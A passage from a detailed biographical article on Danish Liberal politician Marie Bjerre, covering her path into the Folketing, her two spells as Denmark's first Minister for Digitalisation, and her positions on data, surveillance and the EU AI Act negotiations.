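# Marie Bjerre: Danish Liberal politician and the country's first Minister for Digitalisation

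## Who is Marie Bjerre, and how did she enter parliament?

Marie Bjerre (born 6 May 1986) is a Danish lawyer and politician. She has represented North Jutland in the Folketing, the Danish parliament, since 5 June 2019. On 15 December 2022 she became Denmark's first Minister for Digitalisation and also its Minister for Gender Equality. She held both posts until 23 November 2023 and again from 7 December 2023 to 29 August 2024, when she became Minister for European Affairs, an office she held until 3 June 2026. On 10 November 2026 her party made her its spokesperson on legal affairs, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Eks-minister overtager retsordførerskab fra ekskluderet medlem* (2026).

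Her party, Venstre, is Denmark's Liberal Party. It is centre-right, although its nineteenth-century name means "left". The Folketing, Denmark's parliament, has one chamber with 179 members. Each party assigns its members policy areas to cover as spokesperson (ordfører), and new members often cover several at once.

Official sources disagree about her time as digital minister. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *CV* of her omits her first spell and lists only the second. The Folketing's handbook of members after the 2022 election gives 15 December 2022 as her first day, and the regional news site Nordsøposten reported in November 2023 that she had lost the post after just under a year. The handbook's editors vouch for its information on seats and ministerial posts, but members are responsible for the rest of their entries, so she supplied the dates of her schooling, jobs and youth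 posts herself. The CV gives the same dates in almost the same words, so it is hardly an independent check on them.

### School politics and Venstre's youth wing

Bjerre grew up in Rødkærsbro, a small town south of Viborg in Jutland, and went to the local school from 1992 to 2002. She told Venstre, in an interview for the party's website after the 2019 election, that her interest in politics began on the pupils' council there. She started at the upper secondary school Viborg Katedralskole in 2002. That year, at sixteen, she also became national secretary of FLO, an organisation for pupils in primary and lower secondary school. A year later she moved to its upper secondary counterpart, GLO, as education policy secretary.

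Bjerre chaired the Viborg branch of Venstres Ungdom, the party's youth wing, in 2004–2005, while finishing school, where she specialised in mathematics. She then moved to Copenhagen to study law at the university and received her master's degree in 2011. From 2007 to 2009 she sat on the youth wing's national board and executive committee, and chaired the committee that ran its training courses.

She was also working for the party by then. The handbook doesn't cover this work before 2010. According to *New minister for digitalisation calls for more focus on the regulation of employee data* (2023), a profile by the finance employees' union Finansforbundet, she started as a student assistant for Venstre and then became political assistant to Troels Lund Poulsen. He was then the party's political spokesperson, the member who speaks for it on general policy. Lund Poulsen became chairman of Venstre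 in November 2023 and still led it three years later. Bjerre had known him since her student days when he came to decide on her ministerial posts.

Her last job of this kind was in Brussels, where she worked from 2010 to 2012 as political assistant to Jens Rohde, a member of the European Parliament in the liberal ALDE group. The job overlapped with the end of her law degree and gave her two years inside an EU institution, more than a decade before she dealt with the EU as a minister.

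### Legal practice

In 2012 Bjerre joined the law firm Gorrissen Federspiel in Aarhus, first as a trainee and then as an attorney. In 2015–2016 she studied at the University of California, Berkeley, for an LL.M., a master's degree for people who already have a law degree. On her return she moved to Storm Advokatfirma in Aalborg, where she worked until her election in 2019.

Her clients included businesses, which she gave as a reason for wanting the business tax portfolio when she reached the Folketing. Little else is on record about her cases. She told Venstre that she had never lost a lawsuit, "mostly" because she had only had a few, and that she had often settled matters through dialogue and compromise. The party's article put her legal experience at nearly ten years, but by the handbook's dates it was seven, one of them largely at Berkeley. The higher figure is right only if her years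 with Rohde count as legal work.

She thought her legal training would help in parliament because she could work through legislation more easily than others and knew where to look things up. She still presents herself partly as a lawyer. When she took over legal affairs in 2026, Jyllands-Posten quoted her as calling the role "a bit of a dream" for the lawyer in her.

### Himmerland and the 2019 election

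In 2016, Bjerre came back from California, started her job in Aalborg and became Venstre's candidate in Himmerland. It is unclear whether the job led to the candidacy or the other way round.

Himmerland is one of the nine nomination districts that make up the North Jutland constituency. Danish voters can vote for a party or cast a personal vote for one of its candidates. Both kinds of vote help the party win seats. Personal votes also help determine which of its candidates fill them, and the national statistics office, Danmarks Statistik, explains how in *Opgørelse af, hvilke kandidater der er valgt ved folketingsvalget* (2022).

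When a party runs several candidates side by side in a district, the votes for the party alone are usually divided among them in proportion to their personal votes there. Winning more personal votes therefore also gives a candidate a larger share of the party votes. The party's seats go to the candidates with the highest totals across all the districts. In the Struer district of neighbouring West Jutland in 2022, for example, Thomas Danielsen took 3,175 of Venstre's 5,159 personal votes, or about 62 per cent, and so received 433 of the 703 votes for the party alone. Parties can instead let personal votes alone decide or register a list in a fixed order.

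Bjerre won a seat in parliament on 5 June 2019 with 8,627 personal votes. In an article meant to introduce her to party supporters, she told Venstre that only Tommy Ahlers, who had already been a minister, had done better among the party's newcomers.

### Spokesperson, 2019–2022

The election put Venstre in opposition to a Social Democratic government under Mette Frederiksen. Bjerre's first roles, in 2019, covered student grants, business taxation, and sustainability together with the UN's global development goals. In 2020 she took over social affairs and disability. In 2021 she became climate spokesperson and took back sustainability, holding both roles into 2022.

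In her interview with Venstre, Bjerre argued that people were using too many resources and that liberals had a duty to leave the next generation a better planet than the one they had inherited. She accused the government of pursuing this through more taxes on business, and wanted to use other means. She had a seat on the education committee and wanted to scrap the "education cap", which restricted graduates' access to a second degree. She also wanted students to have more freedom to shape their courses, with time abroad or in work placements.

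In the same interview, she said she was not a hardliner and looked for compromise. She named as a model Christian Mejdahl, a Venstre veteran from her constituency, who spoke his mind but always behaved decently. New members tend to say such things to their party's website, so the climate portfolio, in which she had to deal with a tax, is a better test.

In June 2022 the government agreed on a green tax reform with Venstre and three other parties. Finansministeriet's *Faktaark* (2022), a Finance Ministry fact sheet, gives the rates companies would pay by 2030: 750 kroner per tonne of CO2 outside the EU's emissions trading system, 375 kroner inside it, and 125 kroner for mineralogical processes such as cement-making. It is not known how much of this Bjerre negotiated herself, but she was Venstre's climate spokesperson when the party agreed to a new charge on business, three years after she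 had spoken against adding any.

Her written questions to the climate minister that year were mostly about costs and delay. In March she asked whether Danish carbon-storage projects might stall or be abandoned by their backers because the state had not settled the terms on which it would take part. Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet (2022), the climate and energy ministry, replied in April. In June, according to a later reply from Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet (2022), she took up a complaint from business and farming organisations, which wanted CO2 cuts to be made as cheaply as possible and feared that sharing the burden by GDP alone would distort competition.

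In August, she asked why the government meant to wait until spring 2023 to make a plan for reaching Denmark's target of cutting emissions by 50 to 54 per cent by 2025. Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet (2022) answered in September.

Farming, which produces about a third of Denmark's greenhouse gases, was a more awkward subject for Venstre in the autumn election campaign. In a television debate on 9 October 2022, the party's chairman, Jakob Ellemann-Jensen, was asked whether farmers should pay the same CO2 tax as industry. He answered that it would be "super smart" if that were possible, and pointed to an expert group that was still at work. Three days later, a Social Democratic minister attacked Venstre for not saying whether it wanted a tax on farming at all.

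In a written comment published in doi.dk's *The Liberal Party says yes to CO2 tax for agriculture with reservations* (2022), Bjerre replied that Venstre did want the tax, on condition that it changed how farmers produced food. The party would not accept one that "sends jobs out of the country and closes down Danish food production". Her answer was clearer than her chairman's, but she named no rate, and the condition left Venstre plenty of room to reject the experts' proposals. The Social Democrats were waiting for the same experts before settling on a rate.

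### Re-election in 2022

Venstre lost about half its strength in the election on 1 November 2022. It won 13.3 per cent of the vote and 23 seats, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Valideret opgørelse af folketingsvalget 1. november 2022* (2022). The party lost ground in every district, according to the title of DK Nyt's *Venstre gik tilbage i samtlige kredse*. In Hjørring, in Bjerre's constituency, it lost 52.9 per cent of its support.

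Bjerre's personal vote rose to nearly 10,000. Venstre was shrinking across North Jutland, so a larger share of its remaining voters there must have picked her by name. Her work on climate may have made her better known, or she may have had weaker rivals on Venstre's own list; either explanation fits the totals. She also faced strong competition from other parties. Frederiksen, the prime minister, stood in North Jutland and won 60,837 personal votes. Inger Støjberg, a former Venstre minister who now led the Denmark Democrats, won more than 47,000. A fairer comparison is with Simon Kollerup, the Social Democratic business minister, who won 9,947 votes in the same constituency, about as many as Bjerre.

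Her standing in the party had also grown. Before the election she already sat on the board of Venstre's parliamentary group and on its strategy committee, according to Nordsøposten's *Magtkamp i kulissen*, which carried an analysis by the regional broadcaster TV2 Nord. The analyst expected her to play a more central role in the smaller group. He did not rule out a ministerial post if Venstre joined a government, although others in the party were ahead of her on paper.

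Venstre joined the new government, and six weeks after the election Bjerre was a minister in a field that none of her roles had covered. She had never been Venstre's IT spokesperson, a job Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen had held for the Socialist People's Party since 2016. Her 2019 interview does not mention digital policy, and apart from her interest in carbon storage, no statement by her on technology policy from before December 2022 has come to light. She may have spoken about it in local debates or campaign material, but she was not known for it when the party gave her the post.

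## What was the new digital ministry, and why did she come to lead it twice?

Jakob Ellemann-Jensen, then Venstre's chairman, rang Bjerre late on Wednesday 14 December 2022 to offer her the post of Minister for Digitalisation, and she had to ask what the job was. She told Finansforbundet the following March that she had so many questions, he asked whether she needed time to think it over. She said she didn't, but she wanted to know exactly what she was saying yes to. She took office the next day.

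Probably no one could have given her a full answer that night, since both the post and the ministry were new. Seven weeks later, she still couldn't tell the Folketing exactly which matters belonged to the ministry.

### Why the government wanted a digital ministry

The government that took office on 15 December under Mette Frederiksen was a coalition of the Social Democrats, Venstre and the centrist Moderates, known as the SVM government after the parties' initials. By then, trade unions, business organisations and companies had campaigned for several years for a separate minister for digitalisation. Finansforbundet was one of them, so it had reason to present the appointment as a success. Bjerre didn't dispute its account, and called the pressure for a separate ministry "intense".

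Digitalisation had belonged to the Finance Ministry as what Bjerre called a technical or "optimisation" agenda, and she thought it had outgrown that. She saw data ethics, surveillance and people's digital skills as political responsibilities that a minister could speak up about. She also expected more regulation from the EU and wanted Denmark to have a strong voice in it. Other European countries already had such a minister. She compared the post with that of climate minister, which Denmark had created 16 years earlier and which, in her view, no government could now do without.

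These reasons don't explain the timing, since the campaign was already years old. Three parties had to share out the ministerial posts in December 2022, and the same reorganisation created a separate economy ministry. A new digital post may have made the posts easier to divide, but this is a guess, and Bjerre gave only policy reasons.

On her first day she took over the gender equality portfolio from Trine Bramsen, one of nine Social Democratic ministers Frederiksen did not keep in the new government, according to Kommunen's *Ministerliste med generationsskifte i V-toppen*. Bramsen was the guest of honour, and Bjerre's speech, *Marie Bjerres tale ved ministeroverdragelse* (2022), was mostly about equality. She said that the main goal of any equality minister must be to make the job unnecessary. Near the end she said "a few words" about digitalisation. She said Denmark was already a digital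 pioneer and the new ministry would raise its ambitions for growth, climate and health, but digital services had to be easy for everyone to use, whatever their age or skill.

She also said that she looked forward to being "the minister of possibilities". She used the phrase in the part of the speech on equality, to refer to people's freedom to choose whom to love and what work to do. But in March she told Finansforbundet that she had given herself the name because digitalisation held so many opportunities.

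### Was she the first?

In the same speech she called herself Denmark's first digitalisation minister. She was the first to hold that title, but Danish ministers had been in charge of information technology for most of the previous three decades.

Frank Jensen signed the government's 1995 *Statement to Parliament on "Info-society 2000"* as Minister of Research and Information Technology. When Jan Trøjborg became research minister in 1998, Times Higher Education reported that his ministry also covered information technology and telecommunications. Birte Weiss's title put IT ahead of research. She left office in November 2001 as "IT- og forskningsminister", according to the parliamentary record, Folketingstidende's *1. møde* (2001). The incoming prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, turned her ministry into one for science, technology and development and gave it to Helge Sander.

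The minister remained responsible for IT after it was dropped from the title. More than seven years later, Sander (2009) still presented the government's IT and telecoms policy to the Folketing, in *It- og telepolitisk redegørelse 2009*. In 2018 Sophie Løhde, the minister for innovation and a Venstre colleague of Bjerre's, introduced *Digital service i verdensklasse* (2018), a strategy for digital public services.

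Bjerre's post was therefore only partly new in 2022. She was the first minister with digitalisation in her title, and it was her ministry's main business. But she too held it alongside another field, and her ministry did not cover telecommunications, which Trøjborg's had covered in 1998.

### What the ministry took over

The government created the ministry by royal resolution, the formal decision by which the monarch, on the prime minister's advice, appoints ministers and divides work between ministries. The legal text followed on 10 January 2023 in an order from the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet), *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2023). Four other ministries transferred responsibilities to the new one.

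The largest part of the new ministry came from the Finance Ministry, which handed over digital and IT matters, including the modernisation of state IT systems. It also transferred the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which runs shared public digital systems. The Finance Ministry kept the State IT Council, which reviews the state's IT projects. The Business Ministry handed over responsibility for the digitalisation of private firms, including their digital security and data protection, as well as SMV:Digital, a support scheme for small and medium-sized companies, and EU matters concerning data and digitalisation in business.

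The other two transfers had less to do with the ministry's purpose. Gender equality came from the Transport Ministry, where it had been Bramsen's second portfolio. The statistics office, Danmarks Statistik, came from the Ministry of the Interior and Housing, which the same order abolished. The digital ministry moved into that ministry's old building on Stormgade in Copenhagen. In March, Finansforbundet's reporter found boxes of paper and computer screens still in the reception hall.

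The new ministry's remit was settled on paper by January, but the ministries were still negotiating it in practice. On 18 January the Folketing's committee on digitalisation and IT asked Bjerre for an organisation chart, a list of the main laws in her field, and an overview of current and coming EU files showing which Danish minister would attend which meetings in Brussels. In her reply of 2 February, *Svar på henvendelse af 18. januar 2023* (2023), she apologised that she could not send a chart or a final list of her EU files because she was still clarifying the remit with the Business and Finance ministries. She listed only the laws that belonged to the Agency for Digital Government, and warned that the list might change.

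For at least the first seven weeks, Bjerre could not say which parts of EU regulation she was responsible for, even though it was one of her main arguments for having a digital minister. Some delay is normal when a government splits up ministries. But the order had given her the EU files on data and digitalisation "in business", wording that left much open to dispute because most EU digital laws apply to companies.

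### What it cost

*Præsentation af § 25 på FFL23* (Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet, 2023), a presentation for the same committee on 24 March 2023, set out the ministry's first budget. The Social Democratic government had drawn up a 2023 budget before the election, so the slides allow a comparison between the new ministry's budget and what the same tasks would have cost without it.

| 2023 budget proposal, million kroner | Previous government | SVM government |
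|---|---|---|
| The minister's own department | 26.2 | 55.6 |
| Agency for Digital Government | 251.5 | 266.7 |
| Joint public projects | 375.3 | 406.9 |
| Danmarks Statistik | 280.2 | 277.2 |
| Gender equality | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Reserves | 155.4 | 120.6 |

Including a smaller amount for grants, the total comes to nearly 1.2 billion kroner. The largest item was joint projects that the state runs with municipalities and regions, including the national systems for digital identity and login. The statistics office cost slightly more than the digital agency. Gender equality, which was also in the ministry's name, received a little over two per cent of the money.

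Very little of this was new spending. The agency's extra 15.2 million kroner came from the Danish Business Authority's budget, along with the tasks that had moved. The extra 31.6 million for joint projects came from the ministry's own reserves. The government did pay extra for the department, the office of civil servants around the minister, at 29.4 million kroner a year. That money gave Bjerre staff and a say in government decisions but funded hardly any additional digital projects.

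The government had also set aside a separate reserve of 10 million kroner in 2023, 200 million in 2024 and somewhat less in each of the next two years for its coming digital strategy. It kept this money among the state's general reserves and had not yet placed it under her.

### Dismissal and return

Ellemann-Jensen, who had given Bjerre the post, resigned from the government and as party chairman in October 2023. His successor, Troels Lund Poulsen, had employed Bjerre when she was a student. Lund Poulsen was by then minister of both defence and the economy, and on 23 November he handed the economy post to Stephanie Lose, who had already filled in there from March to August while Ellemann-Jensen was on sick leave, according to DK Nyt's *Venstre skifter ud på flere ministerposter*. He also replaced two sitting ministers. Morten Dahlin took over from Louise Schack Elholm, whose fields included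 church affairs and Nordic cooperation, and Mia Wagner took over from Bjerre.

So only one of the three changes was necessary. Lund Poulsen explained the reshuffle publicly in general terms, saying he was convinced that he had "put together a powerful team", according to *Venstre announce Danish minister reshuffle* (2023), a notice from the ALDE Party, the European party to which Venstre belongs. Venstre thanked Bjerre and Elholm on social media for their great effort.

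Reporting for Reuters, Birkebaek (2023) noted that Venstre had fallen in the polls since joining the government, and that Wagner was best known to the public as an investor on the Danish version of *Shark Tank*. He didn't connect the two, but the new chairman of a party losing support may have wanted a minister whom voters would recognise. Wagner was also a lawyer who had run a group of internet companies and co-founded an investment platform for female entrepreneurs, experience that suited both halves of the post.

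Bjerre had not expected the change. In remarks to TV2 Nord, which Nordsøposten carried the same day, she called Wagner "an absolutely fantastic scoop" and an obvious choice for both fields. She said that Venstre now had a better team of ministers than before, and that choosing the team was up to the chairman. She was visibly moved and sorry to leave her staff. She did not yet know what she would do in the parliamentary group, but described herself as a team player.

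Dismissed ministers who hope for another post tend to talk this way, so her praise is weak evidence of what she thought of the decision. But it meant she had not damaged her political relationships, which soon became important.

Wagner fell ill and resigned on 7 December, after 14 days, and Bjerre took back both posts the same day. She was an obvious replacement because she had led the ministry for 343 days, knew its people, and had had barely two weeks to take up anything else. EU negotiators also reached agreement that month on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, so it was a poor time to train another newcomer. Whether Lund Poulsen reasoned this way is unknown. But he could have chosen someone else, and his readiness to take Bjerre back suggests that in November he had wanted Wagner more than he had wanted to be rid of her.

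Her second spell lasted 266 days.

### The ministry after her

On 29 August 2024 Frederiksen reshuffled her government again. Bjerre moved to European affairs, and her old post passed from Venstre to the Moderates. That day's royal resolution (Statsministeriet, 2024) lists the new digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, as a "special adviser", the Danish term for a minister's political aide. According to her official biography, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister for Digital Affairs*, she had held that job in the Foreign Ministry only since July, after a year and a half as the Moderates' head of politics. DK Nyt's *Fire nye ministre i rekordstor regering* described the appointment as unexpected.

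Stage Olsen got a considerably stronger ministry than Bjerre had ever had. Under Statsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2024), the order that put the reshuffle into law, five ministries gave up work to it:

- Climate and energy handed over telecommunications, including radio frequencies and mobile masts.
- Culture handed over social media and gaming.
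- Business handed over the regulation of tech companies, including supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It kept the EU's separate law on fair digital markets.
- Interior and health handed over the civil registration system, which gives every resident a personal number.
- Finance handed over its remaining responsibility for digitalisation, including the secretariat of a task force on AI in the public sector.

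The list also shows what Bjerre had lacked. Throughout her time as digital minister, other ministers were in charge of telecoms, social media and the regulation of the tech giants, and the Finance Ministry still held part of the digital field that it had supposedly given up in 2022. It didn't give up everything in 2024 either. Stage Olsen told the Folketing's digital committee on 6 September that the State IT Council and the state's own IT provider would stay with the Finance Ministry.

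In exchange, the ministry lost digital information security to a new Ministry for Civil Security and Emergency Preparedness, and gender equality to the environment minister, Magnus Heunicke. Stage Olsen therefore became the first Danish minister whose ministry covered only digitalisation.

That arrangement lasted 21 months. When Frederiksen formed her next government on 3 June 2026, a royal resolution abolished the separate digital ministry and merged it into the Ministry of Higher Education and Science (Statsministeriet, 2026). Christina Egelund, a Moderate who already led that ministry, became minister for research, education and digitalisation. This put IT back with research, as it had been under Jensen and Weiss. Bjerre's comparison with the climate post has held up only in part, because Denmark still has a minister with digitalisation in the title but no longer has a ministry for it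 alone. Gender equality moved to its fourth ministry in less than four years, under the employment minister, Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen.

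## What did she do and argue for as minister, above all on AI?

As digital minister, Bjerre had little new money to spend, and other ministers were in charge of telecoms and the tech giants. Much of her work was therefore taking positions in the Folketing and in the EU negotiations on the AI Act.

Bjerre was an enthusiast who told Finansforbundet in a March 2023 interview that seizing development rather than fearing it was a very liberal view of the world. She called herself a minister of possibilities, yet she also raised two ideas that would give the state a larger role.

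One was regulation of how employers monitor their staff. She had seen companies collect detailed data on individual employees, including how long someone spends reading an email, and this made her "very concerned". She was speaking to a trade union, which was likely to welcome that answer.

The other was state ownership of critical digital infrastructure, which she called "crucial". She compared it with energy, where the state owns the supply lines and private companies build wind turbines and solar parks. By December she had narrowed this position. When Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party (SF) asked whether critical digital infrastructure should be publicly owned, Bjerre replied in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. november 2023* (2023) that the state should own it where that made sense and control the rest through regulation and supervision.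 She pointed out that the telephone network was private.

Meanwhile, a French company had bought the supplier of MitID, Denmark's national digital identity, from an Italian company. Bjerre (2023) saw no problem, because the public sector and the banks still owned MitID itself. Her December position was weaker than her March position but closer to how Danish infrastructure already worked.

### Data and surveillance

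Bjerre seems to have worried more about employers' use of data than about the state's. On 19 April 2023 the Folketing's committee on digitalisation and IT held a consultation, where a minister has to answer questions in person. Bech-Nielsen had asked for it because of an article in the American magazine WIRED that called the Danish welfare state a "surveillance nightmare". The article was about how Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays pensions and other benefits, matches public registers to find people who receive money they aren't entitled to.

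Bjerre thought the label was very inaccurate, according to her speaking notes, *Digitaliseringsminister og minister for ligestilling Marie Bjerres talepapir* (2023). Udbetaling Danmark had paid about 241 billion kroner to 2.4 million people in 2021, and she saw a duty to check that the money went to the right people. The system only selected cases, and employees then investigated each one. Without it, inspectors would rely more on anonymous tips, gut feeling and random checks, which she suggested might be more intrusive.

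That is a good argument about how the authority picks its suspects, but Bech-Nielsen had also asked about the growing amount of data the state combines on its citizens. On that, Bjerre mostly passed on assurances from the Employment Ministry, which was responsible for the authority. The ministry said the matching had a legal basis, had to be proportionate, and could not include sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. Bjerre did not announce stricter rules.

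### Waiting for the EU

Two weeks later, on 3 May, the same committee questioned her about AI. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been available for five months, and Italy's data protection authority had recently ended a temporary ban on it. According to her speaking notes, published by Folketinget, Bjerre said people shouldn't become frightened of technology. Nearly a quarter of Danish companies had used AI in 2021, the highest share in the EU. Hospitals were using it to analyse breast cancer scans, and she thought it would be unethical not to use that potential.

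Her approach had "two legs", investment in innovation and firm rules to protect citizens, companies and Danish values. The rules were to come from the EU, and she had no plans to propose Danish AI legislation before the AI Act negotiations were over. She was "very worried" about whether companies like OpenAI protected personal data well enough, but left that to the data protection authorities, which were already looking into it.

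At a meeting with AI experts around the same time, she went further and said that existing rules "should be sufficient" and only needed elaborating, according to CPH Post's *2023: A Wait Odyssey*. Grit Munk, an adviser at the engineers' association IDA, objected that the Act would probably not take effect in Denmark before 2025 or 2026. Munk wanted tougher rules in the meantime, especially for vulnerable children who might mistake a chatbot for a friend.

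Bjerre had earlier said that existing rules were enough, but in her written answer of 12 June, Folketinget's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Peter Kofod (DF) stillet den 15. maj 2023*, she acknowledged a need to look at further regulation. She added that if politicians wanted to regulate the basic problems with AI, they had to do it in the EU. At home she offered companies guidance on safe use of AI and recommended the D-mark, a Danish label for data ethics.

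Nine days after the May consultation, SF's Bech-Nielsen (2023) put forward 16 proposals in *Hvordan vi høster gevinsterne af AI-teknologi & regulerer kunstig intelligens og techgiganterne*. They included temporary regulation until the AI Act applied, an independent AI supervisor, labels on AI-generated products, a citizens' assembly, and asylum in Denmark for whistleblowers from the tech industry. Until the Act was in place, she wanted everyone from ministries to private citizens to follow a precautionary principle.

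SF and Bjerre were closer than this suggests. SF had supported Denmark's position on the AI Act in 2022, and its temporary regulation would have started with a committee to find gaps in Danish law. They differed more on what to do that summer. Bech-Nielsen wanted a minister to tell municipalities in writing not to use ChatGPT in casework involving personal data, while Bjerre relied on existing data protection law and voluntary guidance.

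The IT industry was impatient too, and in a newspaper article on 29 May it urged Denmark not to wait for the EU. On 6 July Bjerre agreed on one point, saying in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Morten Messerschmidt (DF) stillet den 8. juni 2023* (2023) that the state could set up a regulatory sandbox for AI even before the Act applied. In a sandbox, authorities guide companies or public bodies through the rules while they develop a new system. It was an easy concession, since a sandbox adds no rules.

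She later came to accept part of what SF wanted on public involvement. In *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 20. september 2023* (2023), she agreed that citizens should have a say in digital policy but did not promise an assembly. They still disagreed on supervision. The government made the Agency for Digital Government, which was part of Bjerre's ministry, the coordinating supervisor for the AI Act. In May 2024, Bech-Nielsen asked how that fitted the Act's requirement of independence. Bjerre replied, in Folketinget's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. maj 2024*, that the agency would work alongside other authorities. An agency that runs the state's digital systems is a less obvious choice than the independent body SF had in mind.

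### Mona Juul and the question of superintelligence

Mona Juul of the Conservative People's Party raised the opposite worry on 9 November 2023, when she asked Bjerre, among other questions about AI, whether the AI Act went too far. Bjerre replied on 8 December that the version then under negotiation did not. In *Svar på spørgsmål fra Mona Juul (KF) stillet den 9. november 2023* (2023), she called it sensible to put heavy requirements only on uses that might violate fundamental rights or cause physical harm. She agreed that the European Commission's first draft had not drawn the lines clearly enough, but said Danish efforts had helped to improve it.

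She had returned to office only the day before, after her two-week absence, so her officials had probably drafted most of these answers without her. The answers are good evidence of the ministry's position and of what she was willing to sign.

Juul also asked whether Denmark should regulate now for the technological singularity, the idea that AI might overtake human intelligence and then develop beyond anyone's control. Bjerre thought it uncertain whether this would ever happen, but she could not imagine it happening without major consequences for society. She wanted rules that developed along with the technology and held people responsible for it. She also thought the EU should not be the only place in the world trying to slow development down.

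Bjerre was asked whether an AI that passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can show human-like intelligence, should have the duties of a human. She replied that fully human-like, autonomous AI was still far off, "if at all possible".

Bjerre did address extreme risks, but only briefly and when asked. She objected to the EU slowing AI down on its own, and did not say whether she would support a slowdown if the United States and China took part. She also did not name any safeguard specifically against AI that people could no longer control. She was more willing to predict AI's effects on work. She expected it to automate some tasks and create new jobs, and wanted it to make existing jobs safer and less monotonous.

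In June the consumer council, Forbrugerrådet Tænk, had asked the government to investigate the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. In her reply of 22 December, Folketinget's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Udvalget for Digitalisering og It*, Bjerre said that she had the same concerns. She pointed to the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on two weeks earlier, and to 100 million kroner for AI research and development in 2024. She also wanted EU rules to protect children from social media algorithms, such as age verification on TikTok, because she thought Denmark could not do this effectively alone.

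### What Denmark wanted from the AI Act

Bjerre gave her fullest account of the Act at another consultation, on 10 January 2024. The committee asked what mandate the government had negotiated under. Before a Danish government negotiates an EU law, the Folketing's European Affairs Committee has to clear its position. According to Bjerre (2024), in *Digitaliseringsminister og minister for ligestilling Marie Bjerres talepapir*, the previous, Social Democratic government had obtained this mandate on 3 June 2022, with the support of every party except the Red-Green Alliance and New Right.

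The mandate called for ethical and responsible AI, but also for rules that did not hold back innovation unnecessarily or cost more than they were worth. The breadth of these aims helps explain why a large majority backed it, and it made it easier for Bjerre to report success on nearly every point 19 months later. When she went through the results, she did not mention one of the aims, a voluntary European label for AI.

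She mainly argued that the Act should regulate what people use AI for and, as far as possible, not the technology itself. The Commission's proposal classed a few uses as unacceptable, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It set requirements on data quality, monitoring and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as recruitment or deciding on welfare benefits. For deepfakes and some other uses, it required only that people be told they were dealing with AI.

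Denmark accepted these categories but wanted sharper boundaries. Bjerre said, for example, that a system that allocates classrooms should not count as high-risk merely because a school uses it, whereas one that gives grades or allocates study places should. The final agreement made that distinction. Negotiators had also narrowed the definition of AI so that it clearly excluded ordinary software such as Excel.

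She was wary of bans. The European Parliament wanted many more of them, but Denmark argued that a ban made sense only where nothing else could deal with the risk. The hardest dispute was over police use of live face recognition in public places. Denmark supported a general ban, with limited exceptions for serious crime and imminent threats.

But this part of the Act does not bind Denmark, because it has an opt-out from EU justice policy. The government was therefore helping to write exceptions to a ban that would apply to police in other countries but not to its own. Bjerre mentioned the opt-out briefly, as "worth noting". For Danes worried about face recognition, it was surely the most important fact in that part of the speech, since the EU ban would not protect them.

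General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT and the model behind it, was harder to fit into rules about particular uses. Bjerre asked the committee to imagine a small Danish company that adapts a general image-recognition system to detect breast cancer. Its product would be high-risk, so the company would have to give the authorities technical documentation. It could hardly do so if the supplier of the original system wouldn't explain how that system had been tested. Denmark therefore wanted transparency requirements for suppliers of general-purpose systems and models, and stricter requirements, including risk monitoring, for the most powerful models. The Act included both sets of requirements.

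The last Danish priority was enforcement. National authorities would do most of it, but the Commission's new AI Office would supervise general-purpose models, whose effects cross borders. Bjerre said this was due "not least" to Danish efforts.

Eight days after the consultation, Stinus Lindgreen of the Social Liberals asked her about an article in *Nature* that listed the risk-based approach among the Act's weaknesses. In Folketinget's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Stinus Lindgreen (RV) stillet den 18. januar 2024*, she disagreed, and said the Act was meant to place low requirements on low-risk software and had criteria for adding new high-risk uses. She agreed with the article that regulators needed help from independent researchers, and said Denmark had supported the Act's scientific panel for that reason.

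### How much of it was her doing?

Bjerre did less on AI as minister than the speech might suggest. When the European Affairs Committee cleared the mandate, she was Venstre's climate spokesperson. The member states agreed on their common position on 6 December 2022, nine days before she became a minister. The new government kept the old mandate, and in April 2023 she told Bech-Nielsen that the common position already mostly struck the balance Denmark wanted (*Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 17. marts 2023*, 2023). She was also out of office for the two weeks before the final round of talks.

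The mandate she inherited already contained the risk-based approach, the narrow high-risk category, the face recognition exceptions and some European enforcement. Her best claim to have shaped Denmark's position is on general-purpose AI. The mandate did not address it directly, because ChatGPT came out about half a year later, so the government worked out its position largely during her time. In her answer of June 2023, six months before the final agreement, she was already asking for documentation for companies that build on chatbots. It is unclear how much difference Denmark made among 27 countries, and the claims of Danish influence are her own.

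Bjerre refused to legislate on AI ahead of the EU, and Denmark did not do so. According to *EU AI Act Implementation Denmark Published Its National Law*, the Folketing passed a Danish AI law only on 8 May 2025, after she had left the post, and it supplements the AI Act by naming the authorities and setting penalties.

The requirements for high-risk systems have taken longer than she expected. In October 2025 her successor, Caroline Stage Olsen, was pressing for a delay because the guidelines and standards were not ready, according to Agence Europe's *Danish presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. The EU has since postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SF had argued for temporary national rules on the assumption that the Act would be in place in 2024, so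 its case looks stronger in hindsight.

### The digital strategy deal

Bjerre's largest domestic agreement was the digital strategy deal of 8 February 2024. Eight parties outside the government signed it, from the Red-Green Alliance to the Danish People's Party, including SF and the Conservatives. Folketinget's *Aftale om ambitiøs og ansvarlig strategi for Danmarks digitale udvikling* (2024) set aside 61 million kroner for AI in 2024–2027, or about 15 million a year. The government had proposed 55 million in November, according to an answer to Juul published by Folketinget.

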